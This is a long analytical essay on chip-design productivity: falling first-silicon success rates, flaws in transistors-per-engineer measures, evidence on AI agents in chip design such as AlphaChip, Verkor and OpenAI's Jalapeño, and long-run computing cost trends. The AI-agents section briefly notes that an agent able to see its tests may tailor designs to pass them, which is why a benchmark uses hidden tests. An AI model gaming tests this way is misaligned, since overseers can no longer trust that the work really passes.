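The rate of first-silicon success was stable for a long time, then fell. Siemens EDA's *Part 12*, on the 2012 round, found that the number of versions needed before production had not risen since Collett's 2004 survey. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Verification Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* gives a success rate of 32% for 2020. In 2022 it was 24%, which Siemens EDA's *Part 12* on that year's round calls the lowest in twenty years. The rate was 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026.

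A stable 30% success rate was an achievement because chips were growing. If each gate in a chip has the same small, independent chance of causing an error that requires a respin, the chance that the chip has no such error is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number of these errors per chip. A 30% success rate means m is about 1.2. If a chip has ten times as many gates and m is still 1.2, errors per gate have fallen by 90%.

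In the same simple model, a success rate of 5% means that m is about 3, so the fall from 30% to 5% implies 2.5 times as many serious errors per chip. If the average chip has grown by a larger factor since 2020, errors per gate have continued to fall. Companies still pay for the respins, but the fall in first-silicon success doesn't mean that engineers have become worse at their jobs.

The survey's participants also changed in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that participants up to 2022 came from industry lists, including the members of Verification Academy, a Siemens training site that Foster co-founded. From 2024 they came from a company that supplies people to answer surveys, and they had to show relevant experience. The recurring questions kept the same wording, but the new participants were more often responsible for whole systems.

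The drop from 24% to 14.4% crosses this break, so some of it could come from asking different people. Of the drops since 2022, only the one from 14.4% to 5% compares surveys that used the same method. The earlier drop, from 32% to 24%, falls entirely within the old method. Siemens's documents conflict on when the method changed, since its 2024 report describes drawing that year's sample from industry lists, as the old method did. The methodology paper is probably right, because Siemens wrote it later and specifically to explain the change. If the 2024 report were right, the break would come between 2024 and 2026, and the most dramatic drop, from 14.4% to 5%, would be in doubt instead.

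Chance is unlikely to explain the latest drop. In a random sample of 320 people, a result of 5 percent has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. A change in the mix of participants is harder to rule out. The 2026 sample included a particularly large number of people working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Many participants in 2024 also skipped certain questions, and Siemens had largely fixed that problem by 2026.

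### Harder chips or newer designers

Foster's own explanation is that chips have become complex in new ways. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), he argues that today's chips differ from earlier ones in more than size. They contain many processors, depend heavily on software and must meet safety and security requirements. Logic errors are still a major cause of respins, but participants also report problems with firmware, power, clocks and timing. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a finished product can fail even when every block passes its tests, because the fault lies in how the parts interact under real conditions.

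Foster warns against treating this as an established cause. The survey shows that several things changed at about the same time as first-silicon success fell, but not that any single factor, such as AI accelerators or safety requirements, caused the fall.

Foster also offers a rival explanation in Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. He points to carmakers, cloud computing companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. They hire good engineers but lack the experience of older chip companies, and many have a software culture, where products can be released and fixed later. Foster thinks the decline is industry-wide but especially steep among these newcomers. He does not give separate success rates for the two groups.

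Newcomers probably can't account for the whole decline. Even if every newcomer failed the first time and established companies still succeeded 30% of the time, newcomers would have to make up five-sixths of the sample to bring the average down to 5%, and about half to bring it down to the 2024 figure. It seems more likely that established companies are also doing worse, or that the new sample differs from the old one in some other way.

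Heavier workloads could affect both groups. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Matt Graham of Cadence as saying that some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. Those companies would be producing many more chips per engineer, partly by checking each chip less. Their projects would not necessarily be shorter, because a company can run several at once.

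Some respins are also planned. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says in the same article that some large chipmakers allow for as many as four. A company in a hurry may sensibly send an imperfect design to the factory and correct it later, but this would still count in the survey as a failure to get the chip right the first time.

Siemens has a commercial interest in these findings, which is a reason for some caution. Foster's article on newcomers ends by recommending Questa One, a Siemens verification product. But Siemens also reported for years that respins were not getting worse, and it disclosed the change of method that makes its most striking trend harder to interpret.

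Respins have become much more expensive. In 2001, ITRS put the combined cost of a mask set and the hardware for testing the chips at about $1 million. Today, an advanced mask set alone costs tens of millions. Four full respins also add 8 to 16 months at the factory, about as long as the entire design cycle in ITRS's targets.

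## Do transistors per engineer measure progress?

Transistors per engineer is a reasonable measure of how large a chip a team can deliver. It is a much worse measure of how much design work the team did or how useful the chip is. Correcting for these problems lowers the growth rate, from 35% a year to 12% by one estimate, but no published correction shows growth accelerating.

### A hundredfold difference between two chips

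Some transistors take far more work than others. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) describes two kinds of chip at opposite extremes. The handheld-organizer chip has 12 million logic transistors, and the target was for ten designers to finish it in a year, or 1.2 million transistors each. A high-performance microprocessor needed hundreds of engineers and thousands of engineer-years, though one processor core had only 20 to 25 million transistors. If "thousands" means two or three thousand, that is around 10,000 transistors per engineer-year, only about two and a half times the rough figure for Intel's 486 team in the late 1980s.

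Processor engineers designed about a hundredth as many transistors each because they worked by hand on speed and density. Processors sell in such large numbers that this extra work pays. The 1.2 million figure is a target, so the real difference was probably smaller.

In *Measuring IC and ASIC Design Productivity* (2000), Numetrics, a Californian company that measured design teams for chipmakers, plotted the person-weeks spent on actual chip projects against the chips' transistor counts. Transistor count accounted for about a tenth of the variation in effort (R² = 0.105). Numetrics calls this "virtually zero correlation", which is a little too strong, because a result like this would rarely come from chance alone. Still, many large chips took less work than many small ones.

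Numetrics instead measures complexity in units it calls normalized transistors. Its analysts list the features of a chip that affect effort, such as the type of circuit, the timing constraints and the amount of reuse. They give each feature a weight, add up the units for the whole chip, and divide by person-weeks to get productivity. The actual weights are secret, but suppose an analog transistor, which handles continuously varying signals, counts as 10 units and a digital one as 1. A 100,000-transistor chip would then have 955,000 units if it were 95% analog and 145,000 if it were 95% digital.

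With these units, the share of variation explained rises to 52%. Numetrics attributes the other 48% to skill, tools, leadership and outside events. But that 48% also includes any errors in the weights, and the regression can't separate those errors from the other factors.

A deeper problem is that such units can hide progress, because Numetrics defines complexity as the effort that a chip requires. Suppose new software halves the work of designing a certain circuit. If the analysts keep the old weight, measured productivity on that circuit doubles, as it should. If they recalculate the weight from recent projects, the circuit counts as half as complex and the gain disappears. Outsiders can't easily check whether the weights have been recalculated. The consulting firm McKinsey now offers the models, and its *Numetrics by the numbers* describes them as proprietary and calibrated on more than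 2,000 chip projects.

The long-run series can still be informative despite the weak correlation, because differences between projects tend to average out in a large sample as long as the mix of projects stays the same. If the mix changes, the average can rise without any team improving. Suppose the share of engineers who work on organizer-type chips grows from 10% to 50%, while the rest work on processors. Based on the two figures above, average output per engineer would rise from 129,000 to 605,000 transistors a year, almost fivefold.

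Correcting for difficulty could also raise the growth rate, if the average transistor has become harder to design. *The rise and fall of productivity* (Collett 2010), by Numetrics' chief executive, Ron Collett, draws on more than ten years of the company's measurements. It reports that productivity was rising in absolute terms but falling relative to the complexity of chips. Engineers were producing more, but chips became more complex even faster, so companies hired more engineers. This is the design productivity gap in different units, and it doesn't show whether productivity growth was speeding up.

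Collett points out that design teams kept growing, and argues that average team size would have stayed flat if productivity had kept pace with complexity. By that test, productivity did keep pace from 2014 to 2020, when the average team in the Siemens survey stayed at about 22 people, although a growing number of small chips may have helped keep the average down.

### Copies that count as output

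Suppose a team designs 1 million new transistors a year, and at first its chips contain nothing else. Twenty years later the team still designs 1 million a year, but 90% of the transistors on each chip are now in blocks from earlier projects or from suppliers. The team therefore delivers 10 million transistors a year, and its measured productivity has risen tenfold with no change in the amount of new design.

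If s is the reused share, the total is the number of new transistors divided by (1 − s). If the number of new transistors stays fixed while s rises in equal steps, each step adds more to the total than the one before.

| Reused share | New transistors a year | Transistors delivered a year | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 million | 1 million | – |
| 30% | 1 million | 1.4 million | 43% |
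| 60% | 1 million | 2.5 million | 75% |
| 90% | 1 million | 10 million | 300% |

A plot of the third column would show acceleration, but only until the reused share stopped rising. One would expect a change of this kind to produce a burst of growth like the one in the ITRS series between 1995 and 1997.

The example assumes that reusing a transistor takes no work. If it takes some, less of the tenfold rise is an illusion. *System Drivers* uses a model, based on the Japanese roadmap group's figures, in which reused logic takes half as much work as new logic. In that model, a team that delivered 1 million new and 9 million reused transistors would be doing the work of designing 5.5 million new ones, so much of its gain would be genuine.

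In the same model, reuse can at most double the output of a team whose tools and skills don't improve. Moving from no reuse to 90% reuse raises output only 1.8-fold. In the same roadmap's productivity series, the first step in reuse alone accounts for a 4.4-fold gain. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong for the typical chip.

According to *System Drivers*, making a reusable block takes two to five times as much effort as designing a block for one chip. If each later use takes half as much effort as a new design, a block that took twice the effort to make saves work only from the fourth chip onwards, and one that took five times the effort only from the tenth. When a company licenses a block, the supplier's engineers aren't included in its headcount, so the company's output per engineer looks better than that of the industry as a whole.

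Reusing IP blocks seems to have saved effort, but less than companies hoped. Design & Reuse's *Effort behind reusing IP blocks is underestimated* (2007) reports Collett's results from 1,200 projects at more than 35 companies. Reuse had more than doubled in ten years, and projects that reused more tended to need less effort and fewer respins. Yet the average team doubled in size between 2000 and 2006.

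Memory also inflates the count, because on most processors it consists of a six-transistor cell repeated for every bit. Electronic Design describes a Hewlett-Packard processor with 2.25 megabytes of memory on the chip, which requires over 110 million transistors. The organizer chip has 8 million memory transistors as well as its 12 million in logic, and ITRS assumes that designing the memory costs almost nothing because software generates the blocks. Including those transistors would raise each designer's output from 1.2 million transistors to 2 million.

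In one ITRS scenario, designers' productivity in logic grows by 42% with each three-year manufacturing generation, or about 12% a year, while the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles. With ten person-years to design each chip, about 95% of the chip would have to be memory by 2016. Total transistors per engineer would still double every generation, even though engineers would be falling further behind in designing everything except memory.

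The ITRS productivity series counts logic gates, so memory affects it less than reuse does. Removing the series' steps for reuse and identical cores leaves growth of 12% a year, which is probably too low. The Synopsys manager recalled that around half of a chip's blocks were reused in about 2010. If reused blocks also held half of the gates, and reuse in 1990 was close to zero, newly designed gates per designer grew by about 30% a year from 1990 to 2009, compared with 35% for all gates. Growth is substantial at either 12% or 30%, but an argument for acceleration can't rely on the jumps of 1997 or 2007.

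### From 224,000 to 2.9 million

The next table puts the estimates for 1999 and 2001 into the same unit, using ITRS's convention of four transistors to a gate.

| Estimate | Year | Transistors per designer-year |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner/Dataquest | 1999 | 224,000 |
| Japanese group, new logic | 1999 | 1.44 million |
| Japanese group, reused logic | 1999 | 2.88 million |
| Gartner/Dataquest | 2001 | 364,000 |
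| ITRS target, logic only | 2001 | 1.2 million |
| ITRS target, with memory | 2001 | 2 million |

For 1999, the Japanese figures are 6 and almost 13 times the Gartner/Dataquest figure. For 2001, ITRS has a table with a target of 1.2 million transistors per designer-year for the organizer chip, and an appendix on the next page with an estimate of what designers achieved, which was 91,000 gates, or 364,000 transistors. Neither number is necessarily a mistake, but treating the target as a measurement would overstate productivity more than threefold.

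The Japanese figure for new logic also looks more like an assumption than a measurement. It is 360,000 gates per designer per year, which equals 1,000 a day for 360 days, more days than a designer would normally work.

These disagreements don't necessarily distort measures of acceleration. If a group's estimates are always six times too high, its line on a logarithmic plot is higher but has the same slope and bends. Combining different groups' figures, however, can distort the growth rate. From Gartner/Dataquest's 1999 estimate to the 2001 estimate of 1.2 million, growth is 131% a year. From the Japanese estimate for new logic to Gartner/Dataquest's 2001 estimate, there is a fall of about 50% a year. Gartner/Dataquest's own two figures give growth of 27%.

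The long record back to the 1970s also joins estimates with different definitions. The growth rate of 31% a year from 1979 to 1990 comes from dividing Gartner/Dataquest's first value by Lattin's estimate, which covers only layout and debugging. If the two definitions differ by a factor of six, as the estimates for 1999 do, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 54%. Output per designer certainly rose a great deal, but we can't tell from the record whether it rose faster or slower than in the 1990s.

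### Exponential chips, linear usefulness

The corrections so far concern how much engineers design, but customers care about what the chip can do for them. ITRS cites a 1998 article by Theo Claasen of the chipmaker Philips Semiconductors, who proposed a "logarithmic law of usefulness", under which usefulness is proportional to log T, where T is the amount of technology, such as the number of transistors. Every doubling of T therefore adds the same amount of usefulness.

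If each doubling of the transistor count adds one unit of usefulness, a chip with 1,000 transistors has about 10 units, one with a million has about 20 and one with a billion has about 30. Going from a million to a billion takes a thousand times as many extra transistors as going from a thousand to a million, but adds the same amount of usefulness. Under Moore's law, usefulness rises steadily, by one unit every two years. *Astronomical Scaling* (2023), by the chip-design specialist Patrick Groeneveld, compares Claasen's law with Apple's phone chips, whose transistor count rose about 50-fold between 2010 and 2022. Under Claasen's law, that increase adds between five and six units.

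In *Classen's law*, Chris Swan (2009) gives the law as a reason not to believe in a technological singularity. He argues that a singularity would need usefulness to grow exponentially, which would require technology to grow at a double exponential rate. In the units above, doubling the usefulness of a 1,000-transistor chip takes a million transistors. Doubling it again takes a trillion, and a third doubling takes a trillion trillion. If each step lasts ten years, the transistor count has to double once a year in the first decade, twice a year in the second and four times a year in the third. Swan thought this unlikely because keeping Moore's law going was already hard.

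The timetable depends on where the usefulness scale starts. If the 1,000-transistor chip has zero units, the chip with a million has 10 and the chip with a billion has 20. Usefulness then doubles over the second thousandfold increase, whereas with the previous starting point it grew by only half. Claasen's law doesn't fix the zero point, so percentage growth in usefulness has no definite value, although a straight-line trend stays straight wherever the scale starts.

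The law is also a rule of thumb about usefulness, which nobody has a good way to measure. One of its standard illustrations is that a modern Ford Mondeo is not much more useful than a Model T for getting from A to B. A reader of Swan's post objected that how you get there matters too. Swan agreed, and gave his own two cars, motorcycle and scooter as evidence. Some uses also appear only once chips reach a certain size, which a smooth logarithm cannot capture. Groeneveld remarks, for example, that chips have become large enough to almost pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person.

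In *High speed*, Claasen describes a feedback loop in which better silicon makes more powerful systems possible, and those systems create demand for better silicon. This loop can keep transistor counts growing exponentially while users notice only steady improvement.

### The wrong side of a square law

Processor speed is easier to measure than usefulness, and it grows more slowly than the number of transistors. In *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies*, Fred Pollack, who directed microprocessor research at Intel, compares successive Intel designs built with the same manufacturing process, so better factories can't explain the difference. The 486 took up 3.1 times the area of the 386, and the Pentium 3.2 times the area of the 486. In general, a new design used two to three times the area of the old one and ran whole-number calculations 1.5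 to 1.7 times as fast.

These figures fit a square root, since √2 is about 1.4 and √3 about 1.7. Pollack's rule is that performance grows with the square root of the number of transistors. By this rule, a processor four times as fast needs 16 times as many transistors (EE Times, *Multicore gives more bang for the buck*, 2007). Pollack commented that Intel was "on the Wrong Side of a Square Law".

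Applied to engineers, the rule roughly halves the growth rate. If transistors per engineer rise by 33% a year, the performance that engineers gain from them rises by about 15%. But the rule does not affect the test for acceleration, because taking a square root halves every slope on a logarithmic plot, so a straight line stays straight and an upward bend still bends upward. Claasen's law lowers growth much more, turning steady exponential growth into growth whose yearly percentage keeps falling.

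Pollack's rule leaves out the gains from better manufacturing, which were very large. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues estimate in *CPU DB* that modern processors have more than 4 million times the performance of Intel's 4004, which had 2,300 transistors and ran at up to 740 kilohertz. A chip with 2.3 billion transistors has a million times as many as the 4004, which would make it 1,000 times as fast under Pollack's rule. Running it at 3 gigahertz would multiply its speed by about another 4,000, for a total of about 4 million. The match is partly luck, because designers also contributed to higher clock speeds and many of these chips have several cores. Even so, much of the progress in computing clearly came from faster transistors, and a count of transistors per engineer doesn't include that gain in speed.

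Pollack saw that putting two processor cores on one chip could get around the square law. Two cores give roughly twice the performance for twice the area, as long as the software can divide the work between them. The second core adds almost no new design work because it is a copy of the first, yet it is a better use of transistors than the elaborate new designs that Pollack measured.

### Why people keep counting transistors

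Simple transistor counts work well for some purposes. Anyone can estimate them from a photograph of a chip, and the record runs from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to about 16 billion in a 2022 iPhone. Complexity units depend on one company's secret weights and do not go back that far. However, only the transistor count in the ratio is objective. The number of engineers depends on whom companies count as designers, and whether they include verification engineers, programmers or a supplier's staff.

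Reuse is also a real advance. *Philips exec finds IP unusable, but necessary* (Edwards, 2000) reports a speech by Claasen, by then chief technology officer at Philips Semiconductors. He admitted that "a lot of IP reuse has failed" but argued that companies could not make the next generation of consumer products without it. Engineers had to learn how to build blocks that work in someone else's chip, and they largely succeeded. Customers have no reason to care whether engineers designed a given transistor afresh or reused it. Groeneveld recalls the old worry about a design productivity gap and observes that design methods somehow "still pull it off".

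This is good support for the claim that engineers can deliver far larger chips than before. It is weaker support for the claim that chip design speeds itself up, which depends on better computers making engineers better at design. An engineer can place a second copy of a finished block without a better computer, though checking the whole chip may require one. The growth rate of new design is more relevant to that claim. On the figures above, it was somewhere between 12% and 30% a year, and nobody has shown that it was rising.

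## Is AI speeding up chip design now?

AI now helps with most steps of chip design and has probably saved weeks on some projects. Nobody has yet shown that chip projects in general have become faster. The most famous case, OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, took nine or sixteen months, depending on when the count starts, and no published figure shows how much of its speed came from AI rather than other causes.

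### Five places where machine learning has entered

Older design software mostly follows procedures that programmers wrote out in full, while machine-learning software learns from examples or from the results of earlier attempts. Companies and researchers now use machine learning to place large circuit blocks on the chip, choose settings for other design tools, write design code, generate tests and find the causes of bugs.

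Choosing settings for a placement and routing tool is tedious work that suits a machine. The best combination differs from chip to chip, so an engineer runs the tool, looks at the result, changes something and runs it again. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an AI agent, a system that runs tools by itself and reacts to their output. Their company, Verkor, builds agents for chip design. They asked the agent for a small circuit that adds numbers at 800 megahertz, and it worked through a large grid of settings until the circuit reached 896 megahertz.

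*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) traces the use of language models in circuit design back to programs that generated Verilog, a hardware description language, and to chat assistants trained on chip design. Most of these systems handled one step of the design process. Newer agents write the code, run the simulator, read the errors and try again.

A language model writes tests for the design, and debugging starts when the design fails one. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an example from a small processor. The third value the processor stored was wrong and went to the wrong place. The agent turned the simulation record into a table, searched it with a script it had written, and found that the processor had executed an already fetched instruction that it should have discarded after a jump in the program.

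An agent that can see its tests may also tailor its design to them. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design AI accelerators, therefore accepts only designs that pass tests the agent never saw.

### AlphaChip and its comparisons

The argument over what AI adds to chip design began with placement. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*, describing a method Google later named AlphaChip. It places a chip's large blocks, mostly memories, one at a time on a grid. Other software then arranges the small gates around them, and the program receives a score based on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded the layout is. Over many attempts it learns which placements score better, and it can apply what it learned on earlier chips to new ones.

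Google claimed that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those its engineers spent months on. Google used the layouts in its own AI chips, called TPUs.

Critics objected that engineers were the wrong comparison, or at least not the only relevant one, because commercial software could also place blocks, as could simulated annealing, an old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Andrew Kahng, who had earlier measured the progress of placement tools, rebuilt the AI method with colleagues in San Diego. In 2023 they reported that simulated annealing and a commercial tool generally did better than the AI method on their test designs.

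*That Chip Has Sailed*, Google's 2024 reply by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, argues that the San Diego group skipped the training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. It also points out that Google had used AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs.

Both sides have a point. A method that learns from experience should be tested after it has had that experience, and Google probably wouldn't keep using layouts that didn't work. But their use in real chips shows only that the layouts were good enough, not that they beat the best alternative, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's private designs. Later claims about AI and chips have the same weakness, since few include a fair comparison with what good engineers and ordinary software would have done.

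### Agents that design whole processors

Research groups have moved from using AI for single design steps to using it to design complete processors, though small ones. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a program that generated a 32-bit processor in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The processor ran Linux and performed about as well as a version of Intel's 486. A comparable design took people about 5,000 working hours.

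The apparent thousandfold speed-up comes from comparing a computer's running time with human labour, and it leaves out the time researchers spent inventing the method. The same paper supports its figure with a 486-compatible chip whose verification took 190 days, which it converts to 4,560 hours. That conversion counts 24 hours a day, so it measures calendar time rather than labour.

The group's second processor can carry out several instructions at once. *QiMeng* (2025) rates it as comparable to the Arm Cortex A53, a design of the 2010s. According to *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (2025), it ran more than a trillion instructions of real programs correctly, and the group was having it made in a 28-nanometre process. A trillion instructions is a limited test, because a processor that completes a billion a second runs that many in about 17 minutes.

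Verkor's agent designed its first processor, VerCore, from a 219-word specification. In 12 hours, without human help, it wrote the code, tested it and produced a layout. According to Krishna and colleagues, the agent also built the main test, which compared the processor's registers and memory accesses with those of a standard simulator on many programs. The target clock speed was 1.6 gigahertz, and the layout reached 1.48. The core covers about 0.003 square millimetres without its caches, while the main die of Jalapeño covers around 840. VerCore exists only as a layout, made with an academic design kit that does not match any factory's process.

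The agent made some odd mistakes. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path in the circuit, as if the hardware ran code line by line like software. It also needed a very precise specification, and without a stated limit on clock ticks per instruction it sometimes designed a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will remain essential, but they predict that teams using such agents will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36, a forecast in which they have an obvious interest.

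By May 2026 Verkor had rebuilt the system around newer models, and Krishna and colleagues report that it could handle tasks 80 times larger. Their main example is VerTQ, an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units that compresses the working memory of language models. The agent built it in 80 hours and fitted it to an FPGA. Some people in the industry had suspected that VerCore was easy because the models' training data included open-source processors. VerTQ is reasonable evidence against that explanation, since Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for this compression method.

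The step from VerCore to VerTQ took only a few months, but two designs can't show whether growth is speeding up, because they give only one growth rate and the comparison needs at least two.

Checking the designs was still the hard part. Verkor had too few servers to simulate VerTQ on long texts, so the full test covered only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context instead of the 32,000 it wanted. The small adding circuit took about nine hours, mostly because of verification. The agent ran 918,000 test cases on it, but two 32-bit numbers can form about 18 billion billion pairs. On larger tasks, Krishna and colleagues found that human review of the agent's work was the main bottleneck.

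A project at the University of Tokyo shows why the choice of test matters so much. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes how the researchers set the goals while AI agents developed a very simple processor into one that can start three instructions per clock cycle and run them out of order. According to the project's records, three late improvements involved 11 human messages, 29 candidate designs and 115 simulations.

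One candidate looked faster in a test of 10 rounds. Over 8,000 rounds it was 10% slower, because at round 238 a part that predicts delays got stuck in a cautious setting. The long test took 3.9 hours in simulation but 24.5 minutes on an FPGA, including the time to prepare the chip. The agents rejected the candidate because of the FPGA runs, then traced the fault and fixed it.

Itoh and Kadomoto's AI agents produced a processor core that did 12% more work per clock cycle than the best published open-source core in the comparison. But it used more than twice as much logic, and the two cores had different memory and compiler settings. The agents clearly did serious engineering, but nobody has timed a human team on the same job.

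### Products and tests in 2026

The three large design-software companies all sell or promise agents. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) lists Cadence as releasing its ChipStack agent in February. In *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, Downing (2026) reports that Synopsys followed in September with Autopilot, a set of seven specialized agents that it expects to make generally available by the end of the year. Siemens also has agents. In *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, Downing (2026) notes that the companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that older tools still check the work of all the agents.

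Cadence has given the most specific numbers. It claims that Maestro, a family of models trained for chip design, produces results of up to 30% higher quality than a general-purpose model, with up to five times the token efficiency (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*). These are a vendor's claims about its best cases, and they compare Maestro with another AI model. Even if accurate, they don't show how many weeks a customer would save. Only selected customers were due to get early access in the last quarter of 2026, so it is too soon for Maestro to have affected many finished chips.

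Researchers have also tested general AI models, with less favorable results. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (June 2026) gave 11 leading models 353 tasks in physical design, the work of turning gates into a layout. It found a substantial gap between understanding the concepts and getting results with the actual tools. Newer models have come out since then.

### Jalapeño in nine months or sixteen

Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI built with the chip company Broadcom to run language models, is a much larger design than any of the research processors. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that its own models had sped up parts of the work. OpenAI called this probably the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip of this kind.

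ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers, in a talk in August, counted the nine months from the first design code, and that the concept for the architecture dates from late 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the start of design work earlier, to the middle of 2024. It dates the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI started hiring the team.

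A chip of this type usually takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

| Count begins with | Months to tape-out | Speed-up against 18 months | Speed-up against 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design code | 9 | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
| Architecture concept | about 12 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| First hiring | about 16 | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |

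A later headline claim that OpenAI halved the typical timeline (Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*) matches the first row. That comparison is fair only if the 18 months for other chips are also counted from the first design code, which Tom's Hardware doesn't specify. If the 18 months include planning and architecture, the second row is a fairer comparison. The third row is probably too harsh, because an established chip company doesn't have to hire a team from nothing.

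Even 16 months is quick for a first chip, but the reason for the speed is harder to establish. In its June announcement, OpenAI credits close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's experience and the AI models. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses a lot of logic across its customers' chips, and that the chip's layout looks highly repetitive, which means less new design than the size suggests. Shan and colleagues take the timeline as proof that AI accelerates chip design. But in the same passage they mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team, any of which could produce a fast project without AI.

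OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has come closest to estimating AI's contribution. Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that the models found about twenty improvements that would have taken people another month, although experts already expected many of the others. If the models saved exactly one month, they cut the project from ten months to nine, or by 10%. They may have saved more elsewhere. By August, OpenAI was giving AI a larger role. Its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with "enabling" the nine-month timeline by exploring designs and shortening the cycles of measurement and verification, but doesn't estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

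The evidence that AI improved the chip itself is more specific. OpenAI told SemiAnalysis that AI assistance cut the area of the matrix units by 10% and of another group of arithmetic units by 8%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but engineers can compare two versions of a circuit directly, whereas they can't observe how the same project would have gone without AI.

SemiAnalysis also watched the finished chip run its benchmark in OpenAI's lab, and the chip did very well. This confirms the design works, which matters more than a fast tape-out. Still, a second version with about 25% better performance per watt was already at the factory in August. If OpenAI ships that version, Jalapeño would not count as a first-silicon success in the Siemens survey, where the success rate is now only 5%.

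Deployment also comes well after tape-out. In its June summary, OpenAI said the chip went from design to "production" in nine months, but in August the company was still qualifying it for production. OpenAI plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out and 22 months after the first design code. With an 18-month design phase, the total would have been about 31 months, so halving the design time makes the whole process only 1.4 times as fast.

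Jalapeño illustrates the feedback loop between AI and chips better than almost any earlier chip. OpenAI's models ran on existing chips and helped design a new one, which will run later models. But each cycle also includes manufacturing the chip and installing it in data centres, as well as designing it.

### Widespread use, little integration

The best industry-wide evidence is the 2026 round of the Siemens survey, the first to publish figures on AI in verification. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants used AI beyond trials or pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work. Participants used AI most for debugging, generating tests, and working out which parts of a design the tests had covered.

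The first number is less impressive than it looks. The survey counted established machine learning and optimization techniques as AI, so a team could have answered yes without using a language model. The participants also included people who work on FPGAs.

The benefits that AI users reported most often were better productivity and faster debugging. The survey did not measure either, and people are not always good judges of how much time a tool saves them. The main obstacles, which did not include cost, were connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results.

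In the same survey, most projects were behind schedule and very few chips worked the first time. If AI had already transformed the average project, these figures would probably show some sign of it, and so far they don't. AI may still be helping, since results might have been worse without it, and companies may be using the time it saves to attempt harder chips.

### Evidence that would show a break in trend

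Better evidence would cover many projects, including the slow ones. Companies announce their record times but not their delays, so press releases would show a speed-up even if the average design time had not changed.

All the projects would need the same starting point. The first design code is a practical choice because companies can date it from their files, though starting there excludes any time AI saves in planning. The chips would also need to be equally complex, with similar amounts of new logic and similar limits on speed and power. The comparison would also have to account for the number of engineers, including those at partners such as Broadcom, because a company can finish sooner by assigning more people.

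Design time should be measured until a version of the chip is ready for production. If AI cuts design from 18 months to nine, but the chip then needs two more full rounds at the factory at four months each, the company loses eight of the nine months it gained, plus the time spent correcting the design.

A lasting improvement on all these measures would show that AI had made chip design faster, but it might not show acceleration. If design time halves once and stays there, output per engineer doubles once and then grows at its old rate. The roadmap's figures show a similar pattern in the 1990s, when the spread of design reuse raised output per designer sharply for two years and growth then fell back.

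The yearly gains would have to keep getting larger to count as acceleration. The Siemens survey comes out about every two years and has only one round of figures on AI. It therefore can't show a trend in AI use until about 2028, or whether that trend is speeding up until about 2030.

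## Has computing itself improved at a rising rate?

Computing improved at a rising rate for much of the twentieth century, although most of the rise came in two bursts. Since about 2000, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown more slowly. AI chips have improved faster than ordinary processors in recent years, but not as fast as ordinary processors did in the 1990s.

### Gray's and Kurzweil's doubling times

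Jim Gray's *What Next?* contains one of the best-known charts of acceleration in computing, which plots performance per dollar since 1890. Performance is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits each operation handles, and the price is what the system costs for three years. Gray saw three growth curves, each steeper than the last: one before transistors, one for machines built from separate electronic parts, and one for machines with many thousands of transistors on a chip.

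Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, the points curved upward.

| Series | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 1890–1960 | 7 years | 10% |
| Gray | 1955–1985 | 2.3 years | 35% |
| Gray | 1985–1999 | 1 year | 100% |
| Kurzweil | 1910–1950 | 3 years | 26% |
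| Kurzweil | 1950–1966 | 2 years | 41% |
| Kurzweil | around 2001 | 1 year | 100% |

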